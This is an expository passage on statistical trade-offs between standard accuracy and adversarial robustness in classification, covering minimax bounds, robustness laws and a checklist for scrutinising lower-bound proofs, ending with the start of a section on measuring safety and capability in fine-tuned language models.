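Smoothness and a large margin exponent are partly incompatible. Suppose there is one feature and β = 1. If η crosses one half, it stays within t of one half over a length of at least t/L, because its slope is at most L. By the density condition, the probability of that stretch is at least proportional to t. By the margin condition, it is at most Ct^α, which is too small for small t if α is above 1, so η cannot cross one half. Audibert and Tsybakov state the general version: there is no crossing inside the cube if α·min(1, β) is above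 1. One label is then the best answer everywhere, and a constant predictor has the lowest standard risk and is immune to attack. Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict only if α·min(1, β) is at most 1.

### Splitting adversarial excess risk in two

Let $\mathcal{E}_0(f)$ and $\mathcal{E}_r(f)$ be the standard and adversarial risks of a predictor f, each minus the lowest possible standard risk. Let $B_r(f)$ be its boundary exposure. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every predictor and every distribution,

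$$\tfrac12\big\{\mathcal{E}_0(f)+B_r(f)\big\} \ \le\ \mathcal{E}_r(f)\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

To see why, take one input x and let Δ be the distance of η(x) from one half. The best standard predictor is wrong at x with probability ½ − Δ.

If the attacker cannot change the prediction at x, the excess is 0 when f gives the more probable label and 2Δ when it gives the other one.

If the attacker can change the prediction, f is always wrong, because the attacker can choose whichever prediction does not match the label. The excess at x is then 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ, which lies between ½ and 1. Averaging the two cases over all inputs gives the inequality.

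The calculation also shows that standard and adversarial risk can conflict at nearly ambiguous inputs. Choosing the wrong label for such an input adds almost nothing to standard risk, since Δ is close to 0, but exposing the input to attack adds at least one half to its adversarial risk. A predictor can therefore lower its adversarial risk by giving up correct predictions in ambiguous regions, if this removes a place where its predicted label changes.

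Earlier papers gave similar exact formulas. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRADES, wrote adversarial risk as standard risk plus the probability that f classifies an input correctly but an attack can flip the output. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) expresses the extra term as a kind of perimeter of the region where f outputs 1. Boundary exposure is easier to bound than these extra terms because it depends only on the predictor and the inputs, while they also depend on the labels.

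A matched result needs both sides of the new inequality. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) uses only the right side, as an upper bound on adversarial risk, which is enough to show that a particular algorithm does well. Proving a trade-off also requires the left side, which turns a lower bound on $\mathcal{E}_0 + B_r$ into a lower bound on adversarial risk.

### Ignoring a label change or keeping it

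For the lower bound, Zhang and colleagues take uniform inputs and let η depend on only one feature. They place M separate blocks along this feature, each with width of order h. Near the edges of a block η is above one half, and in the middle it is below one half, in both cases by an amount of order h^β, which is as far as the smoothness condition lets η move over such a short distance. Outside the blocks, label 1 is always more probable.

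A predictor has two options in each block:

- It can ignore the change and give the same label throughout. It is then wrong in the middle or near the edges, over a length of order h, and each error adds an amount of order h^β. Its excess standard risk rises by at least $c_1h^{\beta+1}$, where $c_1$ is a constant.
- It can keep the change and give both labels. Its prediction then switches somewhere in the block, and an attacker can flip the prediction for inputs close to the switch. At least a length of r/4 within the block is exposed.

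Each block therefore adds at least a constant times min{h^{β+1}, r} to the sum of excess standard risk and exposure. With several features, the same argument applies along every line parallel to the chosen one, and averaging over the lines gives the same bound.

The margin condition limits the number of blocks, M. Throughout the blocks, η is within about h^β of one half, so their total width Mh can be at most of order h^{αβ}. The largest possible M is therefore of order $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$. If αβ is below 1, narrower blocks can be more numerous, and the trade-off appears in this case.

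Without a budget, the worst blocks for the predictor are those for which both options cost the same, so that h^{β+1} = r. It can ignore narrower blocks cheaply, and wider blocks are fewer and so expose less in total. At this width the total is of order Mr, which gives an unavoidable adversarial excess risk of order

$$r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

No sample appears anywhere in this argument, so the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution.

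### Counting the blocks that a budget protects

Now suppose that the excess standard risk must stay within a budget ε. Ignoring a block uses up at least $c_1h^{\beta+1}$ of the budget, so a predictor can ignore at most $\mathcal{E}_0(f)/(c_1h^{\beta+1})$ of the M blocks. Every other block exposes a length of at least r/4. This gives the counting inequality

$$B_r(f)\ \ge\ \frac r4\left\{M-\frac{\mathcal{E}_0(f)}{c_1h^{\beta+1}}\right\}.$$

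With several features, different lines through the cube may ignore different blocks. The inequality still holds because its right side is linear in $\mathcal{E}_0(f)$, so averaging over lines preserves it. Averaging over samples preserves it for the same reason, so the inequality applies to any learner whose expected excess standard risk is at most ε, even if the learner's excess risk is above ε on some samples.

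The remaining step is to choose h. Zhang and colleagues make the blocks just wide enough that ignoring all of them would cost at least 2ε. A learner within the budget then has to keep at least half of them on average, and its expected exposure is at least rM/8. The cost of ignoring every block is of order Mh^{β+1}, or h^{β(1+α)}, so h has to be of order $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$. The blocks also have to be at least as wide as r. Putting the resulting h into M gives a lower bound of order

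$$\min\Big\{r^{\alpha\beta},\ \ r\,\varepsilon^{-\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{\beta(1+\alpha)}}\Big\}.$$

A tighter budget forces the learner to respect narrower blocks, and there are more of those.

A separate construction, based on Assouad's lemma, supplies the statistical term, which is the loss from having only n examples and which the blocks do not capture. Zhang and colleagues divide a small box into cells and set η above or below one half by an amount of order δ in the core of each cell, where δ is the accuracy to which n examples can determine η. The cells are so small that a learner gets at least a quarter of them wrong on average. Together the cells have probability of order δ^α, and errors add risk of order δ per unit of probability, so the total added risk is again of order δ^{1+α}. This lower bound is on standard risk, so no learner can meet a budget below a small constant times this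 rate.

A learner's worst-case risk is at least as large as each of the two lower bounds, and so at least half their sum.

### A classifier that moves along the curve

For the upper bound, Zhang and colleagues divide the cube into cells of width h, called the bandwidth, and fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell. The predictor outputs 1 wherever the polynomial is at least one half.

If h is at least of order $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, each cell contains enough examples for the polynomial to be within about h^β of η with high probability. The excess standard risk is then at most of order h^{β(1+α)}, by the same margin argument as before.

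The exposure takes more work. The predicted label is likely to change only in cells where η comes within about h^β of one half, and these have a total probability of at most order h^{αβ}. With one feature, that makes about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ cells. A polynomial of limited degree crosses one half only a few times, so each cell contains only a few label changes, and each change exposes a length of at most 2r. The total exposure is at most of order

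$$r\,h^{\alpha\beta-1}.$$

With $d$ features there are about $h^{\alpha\beta-d}$ such cells, each with an exposed volume of at most order $rh^{d-1}$, which gives the same total. When $r$ is larger than $h$, the exposure is at most of order $r^{\alpha\beta}$, by a different argument.

The upper and lower bounds match because the classifier has about as many label changes as the worst distribution has blocks. A wider bandwidth smooths away more label changes, which lowers exposure and raises standard risk. The best bandwidth is the widest that the budget allows, up to a limit of order $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. Beyond that limit, further smoothing raises standard risk by more than it lowers exposure. The corresponding limit for regression under attack is much narrower, of order $r$, so classification needs more smoothing.

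This choice requires knowing the smoothness. Zhang and colleagues also give a classifier for the problem without a budget that doesn't require this knowledge. It sets aside about n/log n of the examples, tries many bandwidths on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors under attack on the examples set aside. They prove that it achieves the best adversarial rate if αβ is below d, but prove no similar result for the whole curve. In one simulation with 400 examples, selecting the bandwidth by errors under attack rather than ordinary errors led to much less exposure at larger attack radii and only a modest increase in standard risk.

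### The three budget regimes

The trade-off theorem assumes that β is at most 1, that αβ is below 1 and that the constant C in the margin condition is large enough. For every budget ε above a constant times the standard minimax rate, it states that the constrained minimax risk equals, up to constants, that rate plus an attack term. Let $a = r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$, the attack term without a budget. With a budget, the attack term has three regimes:

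| Budget | Range of ε | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | At most $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ | $r^{\alpha\beta}$ |
| Moderate | Between $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ and $a$ | $r\,\varepsilon^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$ |
| Loose | Above $a$ | $a$ |

Under a tight budget, the learner has to keep almost every label change at least as wide as the attack radius, and a slightly larger budget does not improve the rate. Under a moderate budget, each increase in the budget lets the learner ignore wider blocks, which lowers adversarial risk. Under a loose budget, the learner can already ignore every block worth ignoring, so the constraint no longer matters.

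The paper also covers distributions whose smoothness differs between directions. The statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, while the attack term depends only on the smallest value. Extra smoothness in other directions helps the learner estimate η, but the attacker can still exploit the roughest direction.

With a budget of a large constant times the standard minimax rate, the conflict passes the ratio test as long as r shrinks towards zero more slowly than

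$$n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

For smaller radii the statistical term is larger than the attack term, and the conflict disappears into it.

The condition that r shrinks is essential. If r stays fixed while n grows, the attack terms with and without the budget both approach fixed levels, and so does their ratio. For β = 1 and α = ½, the ratio's limit is of order $r^{-1/4}$, which is about 2 for a radius of r = 0.05.

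### How large is the conflict?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one feature, smoothness 1, margin exponent ½ and an attack radius of $n^{-1/2}$. The best standard rate is then also $n^{-1/2}$. The attack term is r^{3/4} without a budget and rε^{−1/3} under a moderate one. A budget of order $n^{-1/2}$ is moderate, because it lies between r^{3/2} = n^{−3/4} and r^{3/4} = n^{−3/8}. The results are

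$$\text{without the budget: } n^{-3/8},\qquad \text{with the budget: } n^{-1/2}\cdot n^{1/6}=n^{-1/3}.$$

The ratio between them is n^{1/24}. With a million examples and an attack radius of 0.001, ignoring constants, the curve is as follows:

| Excess standard risk allowed | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| 0.002 | 0.0079 |
| 0.004 | 0.0063 |
| 0.0056 or more | 0.0056 |

Requiring the best standard rate makes the adversarial excess risk about 1.8 times as large as it has to be. The ratio grows without limit, as a structural trade-off requires, but it reaches 10 only at 10²⁴ examples. The theorem also doesn't specify the constants in either bound, and they could easily outweigh a factor of 1.8. So for a dataset of realistic size, the theorem does not show that the conflict is large enough to notice.

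Other radii give a somewhat larger effect. For the same smoothness and margin, the formulas give a maximum ratio of n^{1/12}, or 3.2 at a million examples, at a radius of n^{−1/3}. For all smoothness values, margin exponents and dimensions the theorem covers, the ratio grows no faster than about n^{0.172}, which is about 11 at a million examples.

### Different distributions at different budgets

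The worst distribution changes with the budget and the attack radius, because the proof uses a block width suited to both. The next table shows the effect of different block widths in the case with a million examples and a radius of 0.001, again ignoring constants.

| Width h | Number of blocks | Exposure if the predictor keeps them all | Excess standard risk if it ignores them all |
|---|---|---|---|
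| 0.001 | 32 | 0.032 | 0.00003 |
| 0.010 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.032 | 5.6 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 0.100 | 3.2 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |

The factor of 1.8 comes from comparing two different rows. Without a budget, the worst width is 0.032, where the two options tie at 0.0056. With a budget of 0.001, the worst width is about 0.010, where ignoring the blocks would put a learner just over the budget and its exposure is about 0.010.

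On the distribution with width 0.010, the conflict is larger than the curve suggests, but also easier to remove. A predictor that always answers 1 has an adversarial excess risk of only about 0.001 there, a tenth of what a learner within the budget can achieve. But if the budget were increased by a constant factor, the learner could ignore all the blocks and the conflict would vanish. The smooth curve in the theorem joins the worst points of many distributions, each of which has a much more abrupt trade-off.

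A single distribution could also combine blocks of every width. Their probabilities add up like a geometric series, so the total can stay within the margin condition, and such a distribution should show the whole curve by itself. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of pattern, with one block at each of many scales, to find the attack term in the borderline case where αβ = 1 and β > 1.

When a distribution has only a few label changes, the best robust predictor keeps them all once r is small enough, because keeping a change adds robust error proportional to r, while ignoring it adds a fixed amount. This agrees with the bound Morris and colleagues prove on how far the best robust predictor's boundary can move on a fixed distribution. They also prove a version for predictors fitted to a sample, which needs at most about $r^{-3d}$ examples. Their constants depend on the distribution, so their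 results do not rule out a sequence of distributions whose blocks become narrower and more numerous as r falls.

### A simulation of the curve

Zhang and colleagues traced the trade-off on one fixed distribution with one feature and 3,000 examples. The probability of label 1 is

$$\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{x-1/4}{2}\big\{1-2e^{-(16x-8)^2}\big\}\big\{1-2e^{-(16x-12)^2}\big\}.$$

Label 0 is more probable below x = 0.25, and label 1 is more probable above it, except in two stripes around 0.5 and 0.75. Each stripe is about 0.10 wide. The stripes play the part of the blocks, and since η is known, we can calculate the cost of ignoring them:

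| Rule | Excess standard risk | Adversarial excess risk, r = 0.02 | Adversarial excess risk, r = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard predictor | 0 | 0.108 | 0.229 |
| Ignore the stripe at 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.156 |
| Ignore both stripes | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Always predict 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Ignoring the stripe at 0.5 adds less error than ignoring the other stripe, because η is closer to one half there. At the smaller radius, the best of these rules ignores both stripes but keeps the change at 0.25. At the larger radius, the best rule drops that change too.

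In the experiment, a learner had to find such rules from data. For each budget between 0.02 and 0.10, Zhang and colleagues picked the fitted classifier within the budget that had the lowest adversarial risk. They calculated both risks from the true distribution, so the result shows the best available choice and not what someone with only the sample could select. Averaged over 100 repetitions, adversarial risk stayed nearly constant for small budgets, fell over a middle range and then levelled off.

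The three parts of this curve have the same shape as the theorem's three regimes. But the experiment used one distribution and one sample size, so it cannot test the theorem's exponents, which describe the worst case over a class of distributions as the sample size n grows.

### Where the theorem stops

The curve holds for low smoothness and a restricted range of margin exponents. Outside that range the conflict can vanish. If there are at least two features, β and αβ are both above 1, and the paper's other conditions hold, the unavoidable attack term is of order r. The paper's upper bound shows that the usual bandwidth for standard risk, $h = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, then achieves the best adversarial rate for every radius up to h². One learner is therefore rate optimal for both risks at these radii, so there is no trade-off in rates there. With such a large margin exponent, η can cross one half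 only in a few places, so there are no narrow blocks that a learner would do better to ignore.

The adversarial excess risk is measured against the lowest standard risk, so it includes a part that remains even when the distribution is known. In the worst case over the class, this part is of the same order as the whole attack term without a budget. But the conflict does not depend on this benchmark. On the distribution with blocks that the budget cannot quite cover, subtracting the lowest adversarial risk instead would leave nearly the same gap, because always predicting 1 has a far lower adversarial risk than any learner within the budget.

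The size of the attack term also depends on whether the attacker responds to the fitted predictor. For perturbations that do not, such as random ones, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xing, Song and Cheng that the term is of order $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ for β up to 1. In the example with a radius of 0.001, that is about 0.00003, compared with 0.0056 for an attacker who knows where the predicted label changes.

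## Checking what a lower bound depends on

A lower bound applies only to learners that satisfy its assumptions. The curve that Zhang and colleagues derived for classification covers every learner given n examples, but many published lower bounds cover only one kind of learner, and another kind may avoid the trade-off. Researchers can check a finished proof by listing everything it assumes about the learner and then, for each assumption, looking for a learner that breaks it and does well on both risks.

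### Predictors from a fixed class

Many proofs assume a proper learner, meaning one that always returns a predictor from a fixed class, such as the linear predictors. An improper learner may return any predictor. In Nakkiran's example with rounded features, every linear predictor was vulnerable, but a slightly more complicated predictor was not. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that the restriction to proper learners can matter even when the class contains a perfectly robust predictor.

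The construction starts with 3m inputs that are so far apart that an attacker can never move two of them to the same point. The class has one predictor for every choice of m of these inputs. Each predictor answers −1 at a single point within the attacker's reach of each chosen input, and +1 everywhere else. These m points are the predictor's flaws, and no two predictors share a flaw.

Suppose that only 2m of the inputs can occur, all with label +1, and that the learner sees m random examples. Every predictor in the class has a standard risk of 0. One also has an adversarial risk of 0, because its flaws lie near the m inputs that never occur.

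A proper learner can choose a predictor with no flaws near the inputs in its training sample. But the sample doesn't show which other inputs can occur, and on average at least half of the predictor's flaws lie near inputs that can occur. The average adversarial risk is therefore at least one quarter. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however much data it has.

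An improper learner can answer +1 everywhere, which makes both risks zero in this example. Montasser and colleagues also give an improper learner that works for any class with a finite VC dimension. It fits predictors from the class to many small subsets of the sample and combines them by majority vote. Boosting chooses the subsets by concentrating on the altered inputs that earlier predictors got wrong, until the vote is right at every point that an attacker can reach from a training example. The vote depends on only a few of the examples, so its success on the rest is good evidence that it will succeed on new inputs. However, the guarantee can require a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

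### Learners that fit their training data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, including the noise. Statisticians call this interpolation. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that it makes regression models much less robust to adversarial attack.

Without an attack, an estimator can interpolate the training data and still achieve the best rate, because it can follow a smooth curve nearly everywhere and jump to the observed values only very close to the training inputs. But an attacker can move new inputs onto these jumps.

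For the lower bound, suppose the true curve is 0 everywhere and each observation is pure noise with variance σ². An interpolating estimator equals the noise at every training input, so the attacker moves each new input to the training input within reach with the largest noise. With one feature, 1,000 training inputs spread uniformly over the unit interval and an attack radius of 0.001, about 86% of new inputs have a training input within reach. Every interpolating estimator therefore has adversarial risk of at least about 0.86σ². If estimators don't have to interpolate, the minimax adversarial risk for curves of smoothness 1 is of order 0.01.

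More data can make an interpolating estimator worse because it puts more noisy points within the attacker's reach. In a simulation with an attack radius of 0.1, Peng and Yang increased the number of observations from 80 to 300. The median adversarial loss of an ordinary local polynomial estimator fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while that of an interpolating version rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

Peng and Yang also prove a matching upper bound, so the conflict between interpolation and robustness holds for every estimator. But standard and adversarial risk do not conflict, since their earlier work on regression showed that an estimator that smooths out the noise can have essentially the best rate for both. Even a weaker form of interpolation does not worsen the rate, if the estimator may miss each observation by a large enough constant times √log n.

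The paper concludes that no network that interpolates noisy data can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. This does not apply to a network that stops training before it interpolates the data. Peng and Yang trained a network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, its standard error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, and its adversarial error at a radius of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The result also depends on noise, because the extra term in the lower bound vanishes when the observations are noiseless.

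### Models of limited size

A related theorem connects interpolation to the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a predictor's output per unit of change in its input. Consider n noisy examples with d features and a class of predictors with p adjustable parameters. If a predictor's average squared error on the training data is below the noise level σ² by at least ε, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

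$$L \ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A smooth fit to n noisy data points in d dimensions requires on the order of nd parameters, although n parameters are usually enough to fit the data at all.

The proof begins with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any function with a small L take nearly the same value at almost every input. Such a function can be close to +1 often or close to −1 often, but not both. Ignoring constants, the rarer of the two has probability at most $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the function fits all n labels with probability at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with p parameters behaves like a list of about $e^{p}$ functions, so it is unlikely to contain one that fits unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

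A larger model can remove the conflict. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth function that fits every example, built from one bump around each training input. Stopping training once the error reaches the noise level also removes the conflict. The law also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, and they prove that it fails without this condition for three-layer networks.

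The condition on the inputs affects the strength of the bound. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the same bound for some distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the class of predictors. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded space and obtains the weaker bound √(n/p). It also proves that, in the worst case, L must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$ for any function that interpolates, however many parameters it has. This second bound is weak when d is large. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.01.

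Bubeck and Sellke use their law to speculate that a good robust model for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. This estimate relies on a guess about the effective number of dimensions of photographs. It also uses L as a measure of adversarial risk, which is wrong because a single steep spot makes L large even if hardly any input lies near it.

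Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and adversarial risk "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for squared error. It proves that if a predictor fits noisy data too closely, and its Lipschitz constant times the attack radius is small, then its adversarial loss is higher on new data than on the training data. This is because a predictor's training error can fall below the noise level but its risk cannot. A trade-off theorem based on the law would need to show that steep predictors have high adversarial risk, which this result does not do.

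### Results about one algorithm

An exact analysis of one training method does not show what other methods could achieve. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) derives exact limits for the standard and adversarial risks of adversarial training, which chooses the weights θ of a linear classifier to minimize the training loss under the worst permitted attack. The limits are for two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ, as the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio.

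How training against attacks affects standard accuracy depends on the kind of attack and on the training data. If some linear rule classifies the whole training set correctly even under attack, training against straight-line attacks leaves standard accuracy unchanged, while training against attacks on each feature separately reduces it. If no linear rule does, training against straight-line attacks improves standard accuracy, while training against attacks on each feature separately first improves it and then, as the assumed attack grows, reduces it.

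Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi say their analysis does not establish what the best possible trade-off is for a given ratio of examples to features, or whether any form of adversarial training achieves it. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 curve does not answer either question, because it assumes the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows and does not determine constants.

One special case is easy to settle for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the attacker can move each input a straight-line distance r, then

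$$R_0 = \Phi(-m\cos a), \qquad R_r = \Phi(r - m\cos a),$$

where m is the length of μ and a is the angle between θ and μ. Both risks fall as the angle shrinks, so any method that improves one of them improves the other, whatever the ratio of examples to features. If the attacker can instead change each feature by up to r, the two risks can favour different weights, as in the earlier example from Bhagoji and colleagues.

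### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Some conflicts exist only because the learner has too few examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even when the labels contain no noise and one linear predictor is perfect on both original and altered inputs. Among the weights that fit all its examples, the learner picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Robust training adds altered inputs, which can increase the standard risk even though their answers are correct.

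They illustrate the effect with three features. Suppose, for example, that the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variances 1, 9 and 1, and that the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The first example is the input (0, 0, 1) and the second is (1, 1, 0). Both have the answer 1.

| Data | Weights chosen | Standard risk |
|---|---|---|
| First example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
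| Both examples and many unlabelled inputs | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |
| Both examples and a third, (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |

The second example shows that the first two weights add up to 1, and the learner splits this total equally between them. The error in the second weight leads to large prediction errors because the second feature varies so much. A third example, with the answer 1, determines all the weights and removes these errors.

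Unlabelled inputs also help because they show how much each feature varies. Robust self-training first fits a standard predictor. Here, it then chooses, from all the weights that fit both examples, those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard predictor's. The correct weights also fit both examples, so this step can only move the predictions closer to the truth. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher standard risk than the standard predictor, and that its adversarial risk equals its standard risk.

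Raghunathan and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10. The extra standard error from adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Robust self-training, which added unlabelled photographs from the Tiny Images collection, had lower standard and adversarial error than plain adversarial training at every sample size, and it helped most when labelled images were scarce. They suggest that the conflict should disappear with infinite data. The shrinking extra error is consistent with this but cannot prove it, because it could level off above zero.

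A lower bound on the number of examples can also depend on what kind of data the learner has. Schmidt and colleagues' bound for normally distributed classes counts labelled examples and assumes that the learner has no other data. The proof does not cover a learner that also has unlabelled inputs, because these carry information about the class means.

### Random answers

Most of the proofs so far assume that a predictor always gives the same answer to the same input. A randomized classifier draws its answer at random, and under the usual definition of its adversarial risk, the attacker must choose the altered input before the draw.

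Randomizing can lower the adversarial risk when there are at least three labels. Suppose that three equally common inputs have different labels, and that the attacker can move any two of them to a shared point, but not all three. A classifier with fixed answers can protect only one of the inputs, because protecting an input means giving its label at both of the points it shares with the others. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3. A classifier that picks at random between the two inputs' labels at each shared point has an adversarial risk of 1/2. Both classifiers can have a standard risk of 0.

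With two labels, randomizing helps much less. Let g(x) be the probability that the classifier answers 1. The classifier can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and answer 1 wherever g(x) is above u. Each value of u gives a predictor with fixed answers. Whatever u is, the attacker does best by moving the input towards the largest g if the true label is 0, and towards the smallest if it is 1. Each of the randomized classifier's two risks is therefore the average of that risk over the fixed predictors. Any linear inequality between the two risks that holds for all fixed predictors, such as the one Tsipras and colleagues proved, also holds for randomized ones.

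Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, prove an upper bound. If moving an input by up to r changes the distribution of answers by at most ε in total variation, the adversarial risk is at most ε above the standard risk. Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature before classifying ensures this with

$$\varepsilon = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

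When r and σ are both 0.5, for example, ε is 0.38. On CIFAR-10, their networks achieved a standard accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against straight-line attacks of length 0.5.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that for some classes of randomized classifiers "precision is not conflicting with robustness". Their bound does not establish this, because adding noise lowers ε but can raise the standard risk.

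### Limits on computing time

Some tasks have a robust predictor that a learner could find with enough computing time, but not in a reasonable time. A lower bound on that computing time depends either on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard or on a restricted model of computation, and the theorem should state which it uses.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) proves its lower bound in a restricted model of computation. The paper constructs a task in which a simple linear predictor is accurate and a relatively small number of examples contains enough information to find a robust predictor. It then proves that no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can find one. An algorithm in this model never sees individual examples and can only query approximate averages over the distribution. Many common learning methods fit this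 description, but some, such as Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, do not. Suppose a label shows whether a hidden subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. Finding the subset takes exponentially many statistical queries, but Gaussian elimination finds it quickly from individual examples without noise.

A lower bound can also depend on an assumption about hardness, which may turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant c above 0. Many hardness results assume this or a stronger version. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could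 be completely confident in the stronger version but that researchers were unlikely to disprove it soon.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both versions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that its model found the core algorithm without human input. Results that assumed the hypothesis lost their proofs, but that does not make them false, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithms may not help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. A trade-off theorem that assumed the hypothesis would therefore need a new proof, even though engineers would find the conflict as hard to avoid as before.

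The 2018 result of Bubeck and colleagues does not depend on this hypothesis. Within the statistical query model, its proof needs no unproved assumption.

### Comparing the two bounds

Even when the lower and upper bounds in a trade-off theorem are both correct, the comparison between them can be wrong if they are for different quantities, distributions or benchmarks. The law of robustness, for example, bounds a Lipschitz constant rather than adversarial risk.

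Comparing risks from different distributions can exaggerate a trade-off. With an attack radius of 0.05, every rule with a standard risk below 0.05 on the striped distribution has an adversarial risk above 0.95. The lowest possible adversarial risk on that distribution is 0.5, so accuracy makes the adversarial risk about 1.9 times as high. On the single-threshold distribution, the correct rule has an adversarial risk of 0.1. Using that figure as the baseline instead of 0.5 would give a factor of more than nine.

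Measuring risks against different benchmarks can make a conflict appear where none exists. In the single-threshold problem, every learner's adversarial risk is at least 0.1 above the lowest standard risk. The midpoint learner's expected adversarial risk is at most 1/(n+1) above the lowest adversarial risk. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.1(n+1), which grows without limit and seems to pass the ratio test, even though the midpoint learner is nearly optimal for both risks.

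### A checklist

| Question about the proof | How to check |
|---|---|
| Which predictors may the learner return? | Look for a better predictor outside the class, starting with constant rules and majority votes. |
| Must the learner fit its training data? | Let it miss each observation by about the size of the noise. |
| Is the size of the model limited? | Let the number of parameters grow, and see whether the bound shrinks. |
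| Does the proof cover only one training method? | Find where it uses the training objective. A bound for all learners cannot depend on one. |
| How much data does the learner have, and what kind? | Let n go to infinity. Then add unlabelled inputs, and labelled examples from the conditions of use. |
| Must the predictor give fixed answers? | Replace each answer with a probability, and recheck every inequality. |
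| Is computing time limited? | Name the hardness assumption or the model of computation, and work out what remains without it. |
| Do both bounds concern the same quantity? | Write both as bounds on the same risk, with the same loss and attack radius. |
| Do both bounds cover the same distributions? | Calculate the upper bound on the distributions that the lower bound uses. |
| Do both bounds use the same benchmark? | Add the benchmarks back, and compare the risks themselves. |

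## Judging safety and capability claims about language models

The same checks apply when someone claims that a language model cannot be both safe and capable. The evidence may be a measured curve or a theorem. Measured curves are easier to produce, but they cannot show that a trade-off is structural.

### What a measured curve can show

Suppose a model answers 73% of test questions correctly and responds harmfully to 8% of dangerous requests. Apart from sampling error, the lowest possible rate of harmful responses at that accuracy is at most 8%. Similarly, a curve through the best results so far shows only that the best possible curve is no worse.

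In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on tasks with checkable answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety training. SafeLoRA compares a model's parameters before and after its instruction and safety training to find the directions in which that training moved them. It then projects a LoRA update onto those directions wherever the update departs too far from them.

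Each fine-tuned model received 1,840 unsafe questions, and Llama Guard, an automatic judge, counted the harmful responses. Each table cell gives the task accuracy and then the harmful response rate, both in percent.

| Model and task | LoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, least harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, science | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
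| Llama-8B, maths | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-4B, maths | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
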